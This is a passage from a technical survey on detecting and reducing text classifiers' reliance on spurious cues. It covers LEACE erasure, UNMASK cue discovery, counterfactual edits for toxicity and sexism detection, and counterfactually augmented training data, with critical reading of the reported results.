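Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, made such side effects visible by training a model to turn altered vectors back into text. They applied LEACE to vectors of biographies from Bias in Bios and compared the results with texts reconstructed from unaltered vectors. Biographies of women lost words such as "babies", "classrooms" and "compassion", and gained words such as "authority" and "adventure". Readers took 66% of them to be about men, compared with 11% before the change, so the texts were not neutral. The reconstruction model makes mistakes, which may account for some of the changes, but the shift towards stereotypically male content is hard to explain as random error.

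Switching off individual neurons has similar side effects. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) identified the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most when the model inferred gender from stereotyped descriptions such as "the nurturing person". Setting them to zero lowered the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 67.7% to 47.0%. But it also lowered the probability of the correct answer from 91.5% to 79.9% on prompts where a word such as "sister" or "she" specifies the gender. A benchmark with only stereotyped prompts would have counted the first drop as an improvement and not measured the second.

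#### Replacing a value

Another option is to replace the property's value instead of erasing it. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, split each vector into a part that linear probes can use to predict gender and a part that they cannot. To turn a man's vector into a woman's, they keep the second part and replace the first with the value that a regression fitted to texts about women predicts from the second.

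They checked the method against real text edits, using 40,000 artificial sentences about people's moods. When gender and mood were unrelated in the training data, a mood classifier gave the altered vector and the edited sentence the same label in 83% of cases. When 80% of the joyful training sentences were about women, agreement fell to 72%. The method was least accurate for the biased classifier, which is the kind an evaluator most needs to explain. It still estimated the average effect on that classifier reasonably well, giving a change in predicted probabilities of 0.280, compared with 0.225 for the real edits.

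*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that the failures Kumar and colleagues found mostly concern methods that remove a property. It uses separate validation probes to test whether an intervention is complete, meaning it fully changes the target property, and selective, meaning it leaves other properties alone. In every layer, methods that replaced the property's value were more complete and more reliable overall than methods that removed it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same two checks to Llama and Pythia models, using validation probes trained only on unaltered vectors.

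These checks are reliable only if the validation probes are. If a validation probe for gender relies on nursing, an intervention that changes nursing will appear to have changed gender. Training the validation probes on matched pairs reduces this risk. Where a sensible text edit exists, comparing the altered vector with the edited text's vector tests the intervention without a probe.

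## Finding context cues that nobody named in advance

The tests described so far start from a word or attribute that the evaluator already suspects. An evaluator who suspects pronouns will swap them, and may never discover that an occupation classifier also responds to "husband" or to the length of a biography. To find such cues, researchers use a program to search the training data for patterns that go with a label, then test whether a particular model responds to each one.

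### Classifying words as genuine or spurious

Wang and Culotta started from words to which a simple linear classifier already gave large weights, so its reliance on them was not in doubt. They wanted to predict which of those words were spurious. For every sentence containing a given word, a program searched the dataset for the most similar context with a different word in that position, comparing up to five words on each side. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matched "under the direction of Kevin", and both reviews were positive. If positive labels count as 1 and negative ones as −1, the estimated effect of a word is the average of

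label of the sentence − label of its match.

The estimate is unreliable when the dataset has no close match. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on the estimate and measures of match quality, using 200 to 300 words that people had labelled genuine or spurious. This classifier ranked a random genuine word above a random spurious one 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Removing the words it classified as spurious raised the original classifier's score by up to 20 points on film reviews where the cue suggested the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg, but lowered it by about 20 points where the cue suggested the right label.

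*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) looks for spurious words without using hand-labelled ones. It compares each word's nearest neighbours in a language model before and after fine-tuning. When the training data linked "movie" to negative reviews, the word's nearest neighbours changed from words like "film" and "music" to words like "disappointing" and "flawed". Only 40% to 60% of the method's top-ranked words were spurious, so its output is a list of candidates. Like Wang and Culotta's method, it considers only single words.

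### Writing candidate cues as rules

*UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, can find more complex patterns. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five superficial patterns per batch. Each proposal includes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For biographies, a rule might check whether the text contains "husband" or "wife", or whether it is longer than 100 words. A program can apply such a rule to a whole dataset and get the same results every time.

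Ravuru and Srivastava first used the system on 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset drawn from varied sources. GPT-4o generated 625 candidate rules. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked each rule against examples, and GPT-4o repaired the faulty ones. The program then merged duplicates, leaving 172 rules.

The program then split the sample 70/30 and used a statistical filter to find rules associated with a label in both parts. The filter's main measure was the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among texts that match the rule divided by the odds among texts that don't. Rules needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant result in both parts, with significance in the first part corrected for the number of tests. The program dropped rules that matched more than 90% of a label's texts, since these might be part of the label's definition. It grouped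 rules that tended to match the same texts and kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

The proposals depend only partly on which model makes them. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o, its proposals included nine of the ten cues.

### Testing a model on the candidates

Before making any edits, *UNMASK* applies the screen described earlier to texts in which the cue points to the wrong label. All ten MNLI cues passed it for both models tested, BERT and RoBERTa.

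GPT-4o then rewrites texts that contain the cue. It has to remove the cue, change little else and keep the correct label, and it may not simply substitute a synonym. The rule itself checks that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended label, and if the answer is wrong, GPT-4o gets the feedback and tries again. For each accepted pair, the change in the model's probability for the label associated with the cue is

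Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

A negative Δp means removing the cue made the label less probable. (The published formula has the edited text in both terms, which is evidently a misprint.) Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

A rule-based check can miss cues that its rule doesn't list. In the published example, the premise is that temples in Nepal may be pagodas, and the original hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited hypothesis, temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style "is unknown". The negation rule lists "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot", so the test counts the edit as removing the negation. If BERT treats "cannot" like the listed words, the test understates BERT's reliance on negation.

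### Results on natural language inference

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same cues in all three training runs. The changes in the table appear to be averages over BERT's three runs.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, in points | Pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
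| More than half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| More than 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
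| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

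The ten rules amount to roughly three cues, since three of the rules measure word overlap and most of the others involve negative words. Earlier researchers had found all of these cues by hand. When a text matches several rules, GPT-4o tries to remove all of the matching cues at once. The Nepal edit, for example, counts as removing four. Each Δp is therefore an upper bound on its own cue's contribution, provided that the edit removes that cue and the other cues push the prediction in the same direction.

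The last row matters most for the difference between correlation and reliance, but it is weak evidence for either. *UNMASK* treats it as a strong correlation that neither model uses. The published coverage and precision imply that only about six pairs in the held-out part of the sample matched the rule, five of them contradictions, so the odds ratio of 10.01 is very uncertain. It is also unknown whether BERT uses this cue. The average change of −7.4 points was larger than for two of the cues that BERT supposedly did use, and it failed the test because there were only 27 pairs (p = 0.113). Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. That figure seems to assume the usual 5% threshold, and at their own 1% threshold the chance is about 15%.

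The edits also contain errors. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, five for each of the ten MNLI cues and five for each of ten cues from a second task, toxic comment detection. The cue was gone in 98 edits, and the correct label was unchanged in 94. Five of the six label errors were among the 50 MNLI edits, and these were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". Even this small error rate could matter, because the changes in the table are only 7 to 15 points. If 10% of the edits changed the label outright, a perfect classifier's confidence in the old label would drop to zero on those pairs, and the average Δp would be −10 points even though the classifier did not rely on the cue. Borderline errors should have a smaller effect.

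RoBERTa provides a partial check because it received the same edited texts. RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on average for the three cues that only BERT used, so changes in meaning probably don't explain BERT's response to those cues. This check isn't available for the six cues that both models used.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to remove the reliance on these cues. The best method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only the cues, so that the classifier learns what the cues can't explain. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Another method, which retrains only BERT's last layer, reduced the average size of Δp by 62% but lowered accuracy on the hardest group of MNLI pairs, neutral ones with negation, from 62.1% to 37.9%.

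### Why no sentiment word passed

The sentiment experiment used BERT on IMDB reviews and on SST-2, a set of single sentences about films. The filter selected ten cues on each dataset, each a list of words such as "terrible" and "crap" or "superb" and "excellent". Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues occurred often enough to test, and none passed. The average Δp was about −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB.

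Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because those words express what the task measures, whereas negation has no logical connection with contradiction. That is a good reason not to call "terrible" a spurious cue, but it doesn't explain why removing the word had no effect, since a good sentiment classifier ought to rely on it. They suggest in their appendix that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, but the experiment can't establish that.

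The edits had to preserve the sentiment. If an editor deletes "terrible" from a negative review, other words must still express the criticism. IMDB reviews average 231 words and word pieces, and most probably contain several such words already. SST-2 sentences average only 19, but the editor still has to leave or supply some sign of the opinion. As with "excellent and marvelous", a small Δp therefore shows only that the classifier could do without that particular word in that text.

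Some evidence suggests that BERT does use these words. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the directions associated with the eight IMDB cues from its representations, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Because of LEACE's side effects, the drop doesn't measure reliance on the listed words alone. BERT also classified most of the crowd workers' revised film reviews correctly, which would be hard if it ignored words of praise and blame. To settle the question, an evaluator could insert "terrible" into neutral reviews, or remove all the opinion words from a review step by step and see when the prediction changes.

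This kind of test suits cues that have nothing to do with the correct label, because a result of zero is ambiguous for a word that carries the label's meaning.

### Toxic comments and worst-group accuracy

The second full application of *UNMASK* was to CivilComments-WILDS, a collection of 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic (*WILDS*, 2020). The annotations also record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

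Average accuracy can hide a classifier's tendency to treat such mentions as toxic, so the standard score is worst-group accuracy. The evaluator calculates accuracy separately on the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each identity. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The score is the lowest of the 16 accuracies. A low score can mean that the classifier flags non-toxic comments (false positives) or misses toxic ones (false negatives).

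Without access to the identity annotations, the search selected six cues that contain identity terms, such as religious keywords and words for sexual orientation. Together they cover all eight identities except male and female. A seventh cue concerned social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three were frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid".

In the test where edits removed several cues at once, both models used all ten cues. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 43 to 52 percentage points for the identity cues, 24 for interjections and 67 for insults, far more than label errors in about 2% of the edits could explain. In a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

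The result for insults fits poorly with the explanation of the sentiment experiment. "Idiot" expresses toxicity as directly as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, so by that reasoning its removal should also have had little effect, but removing it had the largest effect of all. This may be because many toxic comments contain a single insult, and without it little else in the text signals toxicity to the classifier.

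#### Correcting the classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one trained on data in which every group is the same size. Someone normally has to label the groups, but Ravuru and Srivastava used their rules instead, dividing the comments for each cue into four equal groups by whether they matched the rule and whether they were toxic. The table gives results for BERT in per cent.

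| Study and training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary training | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, hand-labelled groups | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| *UNMASK*, ordinary training | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| *UNMASK*, groups from single words | 68.2 | 90.5 |
| *UNMASK*, groups from its own rules | 71.8 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa improved from 55.7% to 72.1%. The rules thus did about as well as human labels. The BERT figure uses the nine cues that also passed the stricter test. With all ten cues, the figure was 70.7%, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

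It is less clear that the improvement came from breaking the link between identity and toxicity. Before correction, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its lowest score came from missing toxic comments, not from flagging harmless ones. Toxic comments are a small minority of the data, and making the groups equal in size also makes half of the retraining examples toxic. That alone might lead the classifier to flag more comments and miss fewer toxic ones. The fourth row of the table also supports this explanation. A simple count of the words most associated with toxicity, put through the same statistical filter, achieved most of the gain, although the top ten words by that count were all insults. Retraining on comments balanced only by toxicity would show how much the identity cues add.

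The single-word approach did better with a different correction method, one that trains the classifier alongside a model of the cues. It scored 69.3%, against 66.0% for *UNMASK*. The reason can be seen in the results for the 16 groups. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues, the *UNMASK* cues made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Average accuracy across the groups was almost the same, 77.6% for *UNMASK* and 78.1% for the single words.

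A classifier that has learned to disregard identity terms flags fewer harmless comments about Black and LGBTQ people, but it also misses more abuse aimed at them. Worst-group accuracy weights both errors equally and reports only the lowest group's accuracy, so platforms should look at all 16 group accuracies. A platform that removes flagged comments automatically may care more about false positives, while one that passes them to human moderators may care more about false negatives.

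### Patterns in reward-model data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. They found, for example, that responses of more than 300 words were rejected more often in one part of the data. In the part about safety, a refusal after a request for personal information was associated with the preferred response (odds ratio 161). In another part, the names of Harry Potter's school houses predicted the preferred response, presumably only because of the topics chosen.

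They examined only correlations and tested no reward model, so the results can't show that any model favours refusals or penalises length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual edits to test candidate cues on reward models, and identifies six that may be exploitable. To reduce reliance on these cues, it has GPT-4o add a cue to rejected responses without changing their quality, then fine-tunes the reward model on the new pairs.

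### Cues that do not fit a rule

*UNMASK* requires every cue to be a line of code, which limits what it can find. It is easy to write rules for word lists, counts and lengths, but hard to write one for a condescending tone or a stereotyped description of someone's career. If a classifier that distinguishes physicians from nurses relied on how warmly a biography describes its subject, the search would probably find at most a few of the words that convey that warmth.

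A language model can describe and edit such properties without a rule. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Biases in the Blind Spot* to study how seven language models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. A model reads 30 example applications, proposes properties that might affect the decision, and writes instructions for adding and removing each one. The system uses these instructions to produce two versions of every application, with and without the property. McNemar's test then compares the decisions on the two versions across 766 to 2,500 applications, with a correction for the number of properties tested.

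The search found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found effects they had not looked for. QwQ-32B invited applicants to interview 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement. Two Gemma models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application was written formally.

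Without a rule, no program can confirm that an edit changed only the intended property. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check this, and it rejected 42% of the proposed properties because the edits also changed something else. To test the whole procedure, they gave a model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain properties, and the search detected 85% of these biases. However, those tests covered only properties already on the list, and the search can't find a cue that the proposing model doesn't suggest. The search also leaves out properties that often appear in a model's stated reasons for its decisions, because the aim was to find hidden influences. An evaluator who wants to include those properties would need to turn that filter off.

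Another option is to search inside the classifier. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that breaks a language model's internal vectors into many features and identifies those with the most influence on the output. A person reads the texts that activate each influential feature and switches off any features that seem irrelevant to the task. In a classifier trained to predict professions from biographies, some influential features responded to medicine or academia, and others to "he" or to female names.

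*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a severe test of SHIFT in which gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data. After removing gender-related features, the classifier's answers matched the true profession in 88.5% of balanced test biographies and the person's gender in 54.0%, where 50% would mean no connection. Nobody had to write a rule or name the cue in advance, but someone still had to recognise it from examples, which would be hard for a feature that responds to a mixture of nursing and femininity.

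## Judging classifiers trained on edited texts

If developers find that a classifier relies on the wrong words, they can retrain it on data in which those words no longer predict the label. Counterfactually augmented data, which combines original texts with versions edited to flip the label, can do this without anyone listing the words first, because any wording the editors leave unchanged appears once with each label.

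Suppose 100 film reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. Editors reverse the opinion in each review but have no reason to change the genre, so the revised reviews also contain "horror" and 70 of them are positive. In the combined data, the word appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and no longer predicts the label. "Romantic", which tends to appear in positive originals, loses its link to the label in the same way. Kaushik and colleagues found that both words were strong predictors in linear models trained on the originals alone or the revisions alone, but not in those trained on the two together.

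Accuracy on revised reviews also improved. The table gives results in per cent for the linear SVM and BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 1,700 revisions only | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

### High scores on edited pairs

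The SVM's score on revised reviews may have risen from 54.3% to 87.3% because it learned which words editors tend to change, so the rise doesn't prove that it stopped relying on context. Workers from the same pool, following the same instructions, wrote the revisions in both the training set and the test set, and they repeatedly made reviews positive by inserting "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

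The last row of the table suggests that this happens. The SVM classified 91.2% of new revisions correctly when trained on 1,700 revisions, but only 80.0% of new originals when trained on 1,700 originals. The revised reviews are apparently more uniform, and so easier to classify after training on similar ones.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on crowd workers' edits gave the best accuracy on reviews edited by people, but training on looser, machine-written edits gave better accuracy on most other kinds of text. The paper suggests that the crowd workers' edits may have done best on the edited reviews because the training and test texts were so similar.

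The problem remains when a language model writes the edits. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, took SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain telltale phrases such as "nobody is". GPT-5 mini rewrote the premises to change the label, and two language models had to approve each rewrite. After further training on the results, ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, got both the original and the rewritten version right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Training only on these pairs lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%, but mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples kept it at 88.4%.

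The same process produced the training and test pairs. GPT-5 mini turned neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions, entailments into contradictions, and contradictions into entailments, so no pair with a rewritten premise is neutral. A classifier that recognised GPT-5 mini's style could therefore rule out neutral, one of the three labels, in both training and testing. The rise in consistency may be largely genuine, but confirming that would require pairs from another source.

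### False alarms about sexism and hate speech

A classifier that learns which words editors change can do harm when those words also have innocent uses. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) studied this in classifiers for sexism and hate speech. The sexism data had 1,244 sexist posts, 1,610 harmless posts and 912 edits that each made a sexist post harmless. The augmented training set was half sexist originals, a quarter harmless originals and a quarter edits. The hate speech data had about 12,300 originals and 10,900 edits in both directions, and the augmented training set used roughly equal parts of each.

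They tested the classifiers on two collections. One contained harmful and harmless tweets from other datasets, all mentioning gender (for sexism) or identity groups (for hate speech). The other was HateCheck, the suite of short test sentences described earlier, restricted to sentences about women for the sexism classifiers. In the table, the first number is for BERT trained on original data and the second is for BERT trained on augmented data. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts classified as harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful posts classified as harmless.

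| Task and test set | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

Judging the augmentation requires looking at more than macro F1, which rose in every row. On the sexism tweets, the classifier caught about 365 more sexist posts but also flagged about 220 more harmless ones.

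Some of the change comes from the classifier flagging more sentences overall, both sexist and harmless. On HateCheck's sentences about women, the original classifier flagged 43% of the sexist sentences and 32% of the harmless ones, a difference of 11 points. After augmentation, it flagged 59% and 49%, a difference of 10 points. Its F1 rose, but it was no better at telling the two apart. On the tweets, the difference grew from 20 to 30 points, so the classifier did improve there. The training sets may also have contributed, since about 44% of the sexism originals were sexist, compared with half of the augmented set. Adjusting both classifiers' thresholds until they flag the same share of harmless posts would make the comparison fairer.

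Sen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the words that editors change. An editor can make "I do not like female engineering teachers" harmless by deleting "female". Because only that word differs between the two versions, the classifier learns from the pair to treat "female" as the sign of a sexist post. This rule labels the pair correctly but wrongly flags a post in which a woman describes the sexism she has faced.

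To test the explanation, they used word lists to separate edits to gender or identity words from other edits, such as inserting a negation. They then trained classifiers on data in which 20% of the examples came from one kind of edit or from an equal mix of both. On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rate after training on edits to identity words, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the mix reduced false positives without lowering F1. The ranking of the edit types was less clear on the tweets. On posts from the training source, the logistic regression classifier for sexism had a false positive rate of 0.35 with gender-word edits and 0.23 with other edits, while BERT's rates were close, at 0.29 and 0.27.

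An earlier study of the same tasks, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), found that edits to gender words were effective for detecting sexism. The same edits that help a classifier catch more sexism may therefore also make it flag more harmless posts.

#### Why hate speech on HateCheck was different

In the last row of the table, false positives fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Sen and colleagues read the sentences that only the original classifier got wrong and found that many were positive about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed words expressing emotion. BERT may therefore have learned to use words like "adore" and "hate" as well as "Muslims".

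This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the errors after the fact. Another difference is that the hate speech edits both added and removed hate, whereas the sexism edits only removed sexism. The improvement did not extend to the tweets, where the same classifier's false positive rate rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Real posts are seldom as simple as HateCheck's short sentences, which often depend on a single emotional word.

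### Features that editors leave alone

Counterfactual editing removes the link between the label and the words editors leave unchanged, whether those words are spurious evidence, like "horror", or genuine evidence. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference. A premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". One editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make a contradiction. Another could have changed "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears with both labels, as "horror" does, and a classifier learns to ignore it.

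They analyse this with a linear model. In a simple version, the label y is 1 or −1, and each text has three features: a verb, a number and a spurious cue. Each feature equals y plus random noise with variance 1. The verb and the number keep this relation to the label in new texts, but the cue does not. An edit reverses the label and moves the edited features to the values typical of the new label. Linear regression then gives these weights:

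| Training data | Verb | Number | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| With edits to both verb and number | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| With edits to the verb only | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Complete editing removes the cue and keeps both genuine features, but incomplete editing also removes the number, because the number and the cue follow the same pattern in the training data. On new texts where the cue is unrelated to the label, the mean squared difference from the ideal model in the second row is 0.10 for the first model and 0.17 for the third, so the incomplete edits did more harm than good.

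Joshi and He also derive a general condition. Let the genuine features and the cue be equally strong overall, and let a be the edited features' share of the genuine signal. The error then works out at (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits and 1/6 with no edits, so incomplete edits are worse if a is below one half. (The published threshold is 0.767, which doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own definitions.)

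#### Testing on unseen kinds of edit

To test whether real classifiers behave like this, Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' inference edits into six kinds. A lexical edit replaces a few words with others of the same grammatical type, and a phrase edit replaces a short phrase. The other four kinds insert words, delete words, change a number, and change a negation. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa either on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind or on 1,400 ordinary examples, and tested it on each kind of edit separately. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

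| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or insertions raised accuracy by more than four points on the same kind of edit, but usually lowered it on the others. The largest drop was on negation, where a classifier trained on insertions scored 14 points below the ordinary one. Training on phrase edits lowered accuracy less, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with several others.

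Results on a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fit the theory less well. Training on negation edits again lowered accuracy slightly on lexical and phrase edits. But training on lexical edits improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes of number. Incomplete edits can therefore help with features that the editors did not change, at least on a task where the ordinary classifier scores low.

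Accuracy on the more varied MNLI pairs rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit, even though they kept the total at 1,400 inference examples.

#### Correlations that editing strengthens

Editing weakens the link between the label and the words left in place, but it can strengthen the link between the label and the words editors add. When Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise hypotheses to turn entailments into contradictions, "no" was among the words the workers inserted most often. Negation was already associated with contradiction in SNLI, and Joshi and He found that the edited data strengthened this association, as well as the one between entailment and hypotheses whose words nearly all appear in the premise.

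Training on the augmented data was meant to reduce classifiers' reliance on spurious correlations, but it increased their reliance on one of the best-known ones, between negation and contradiction. One test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary examples and 49.6% after training on the same amount of augmented data. On natural MNLI pairs in which a negated hypothesis is not a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary data and 55.7% with augmented data.

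### Comparison with ordinary data

Adding edited texts also makes a training set larger, which usually helps by itself. To control for this, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI originals plus 6,600 edits, on 8,300 unedited SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 runs for each training set (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*).

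On MNLI, classifiers trained on the augmented set did about as well as those trained on an ordinary set of the same size, and both beat classifiers trained on the 1,700 originals alone. On the negation test just described, the augmented set did worse than even the originals alone. Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the augmented set, which contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. They conclude that if an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new example, there is no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

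Kaushik and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison for sentiment and got the opposite result. They trained five kinds of classifier on 3,400 film reviews, either all originals or half originals and half revisions, and tested them on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Training on the mixed set gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, where accuracy was 0.7 points lower. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp, and naive Bayes gained between 9 and 16 points.

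Both results can be right, because the tasks and the data differ. Opinion words provide most of the evidence about sentiment in any kind of review, and editors change those words. The noise test is consistent with this, since the edited words were the ones that remained useful on Yelp and Amazon. In natural language inference, almost any word can decide the label, so editors are more likely to miss features that matter. The inference data also has fewer distinct scenes for its size, because it has five versions of each original pair, while the sentiment data has only two versions of each review.

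The strength of the classifier probably also matters. In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, BERT did about as well with augmented data (60.2%) as with ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse (70.0% compared with 73.8%). Augmented inference data beat ordinary data on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. On the yes-or-no questions, adding more edits worsened results on a new dataset.

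The case for augmentation is therefore fairly good for sentiment when training sets are small and models are simpler, but weak for inference. A developer who can collect plenty of ordinary examples from several sources may gain more from those than from augmentation.

### Edits written by language models

Generating edits with language models costs less than having people write them, but it doesn't solve the problem of variety, and it introduces wrong labels. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared edits by people, ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. On new datasets, human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and generated edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones. Flan-T5 and Polyjuice often changed too little to flip the label, so a post labelled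 harmless could still be sexist.

The number of edits also affects accuracy. In *CREST* (2023), generated edits amounting to 4% of a film review dataset improved accuracy on every new domain, and by more than human edits did. When the edits amounted to 85%, accuracy on new domains began to fall.

More recent systems give up minimal editing for more variety. In *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model breaks a text into short subject-predicate-object statements. Words that most of a set of classifiers rely on count as genuine evidence, and words that only a minority rely on count as possibly spurious. The language model changes the statements that contain genuine evidence so that the label flips, and leaves those with possibly spurious words unchanged. A program then shuffles the remaining statements, deletes a few and swaps gendered words, and the language model writes a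 new text from the result.

A majority vote among classifiers is a questionable way to identify spurious words. If most of the classifiers have learned to associate "horror" with bad films, the word will be counted as genuine evidence.

On film reviews that people had edited, BERT scored 52.3% without *CoBA*'s texts in its training data and 87.2% with them. This large gain starts from a strangely low baseline. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on revised reviews after training on only 1,707 originals, and 88.3% after training on 19,000. On edited inference pairs, *CoBA*'s texts raised the score from 70.2% to 75.8%, while AutoCAD, an older minimal-editing method, reached 75.6%.

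Jin and colleagues also report scores for classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews and tested on other text. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance performance.

| Training data | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| AutoCAD (minimal label-flipping edits) | 80.1 | 73.6 |
| AugGPT (general augmentation by a language model) | 83.0 | 71.6 |
| *CoBA* | 83.2 | 74.0 |

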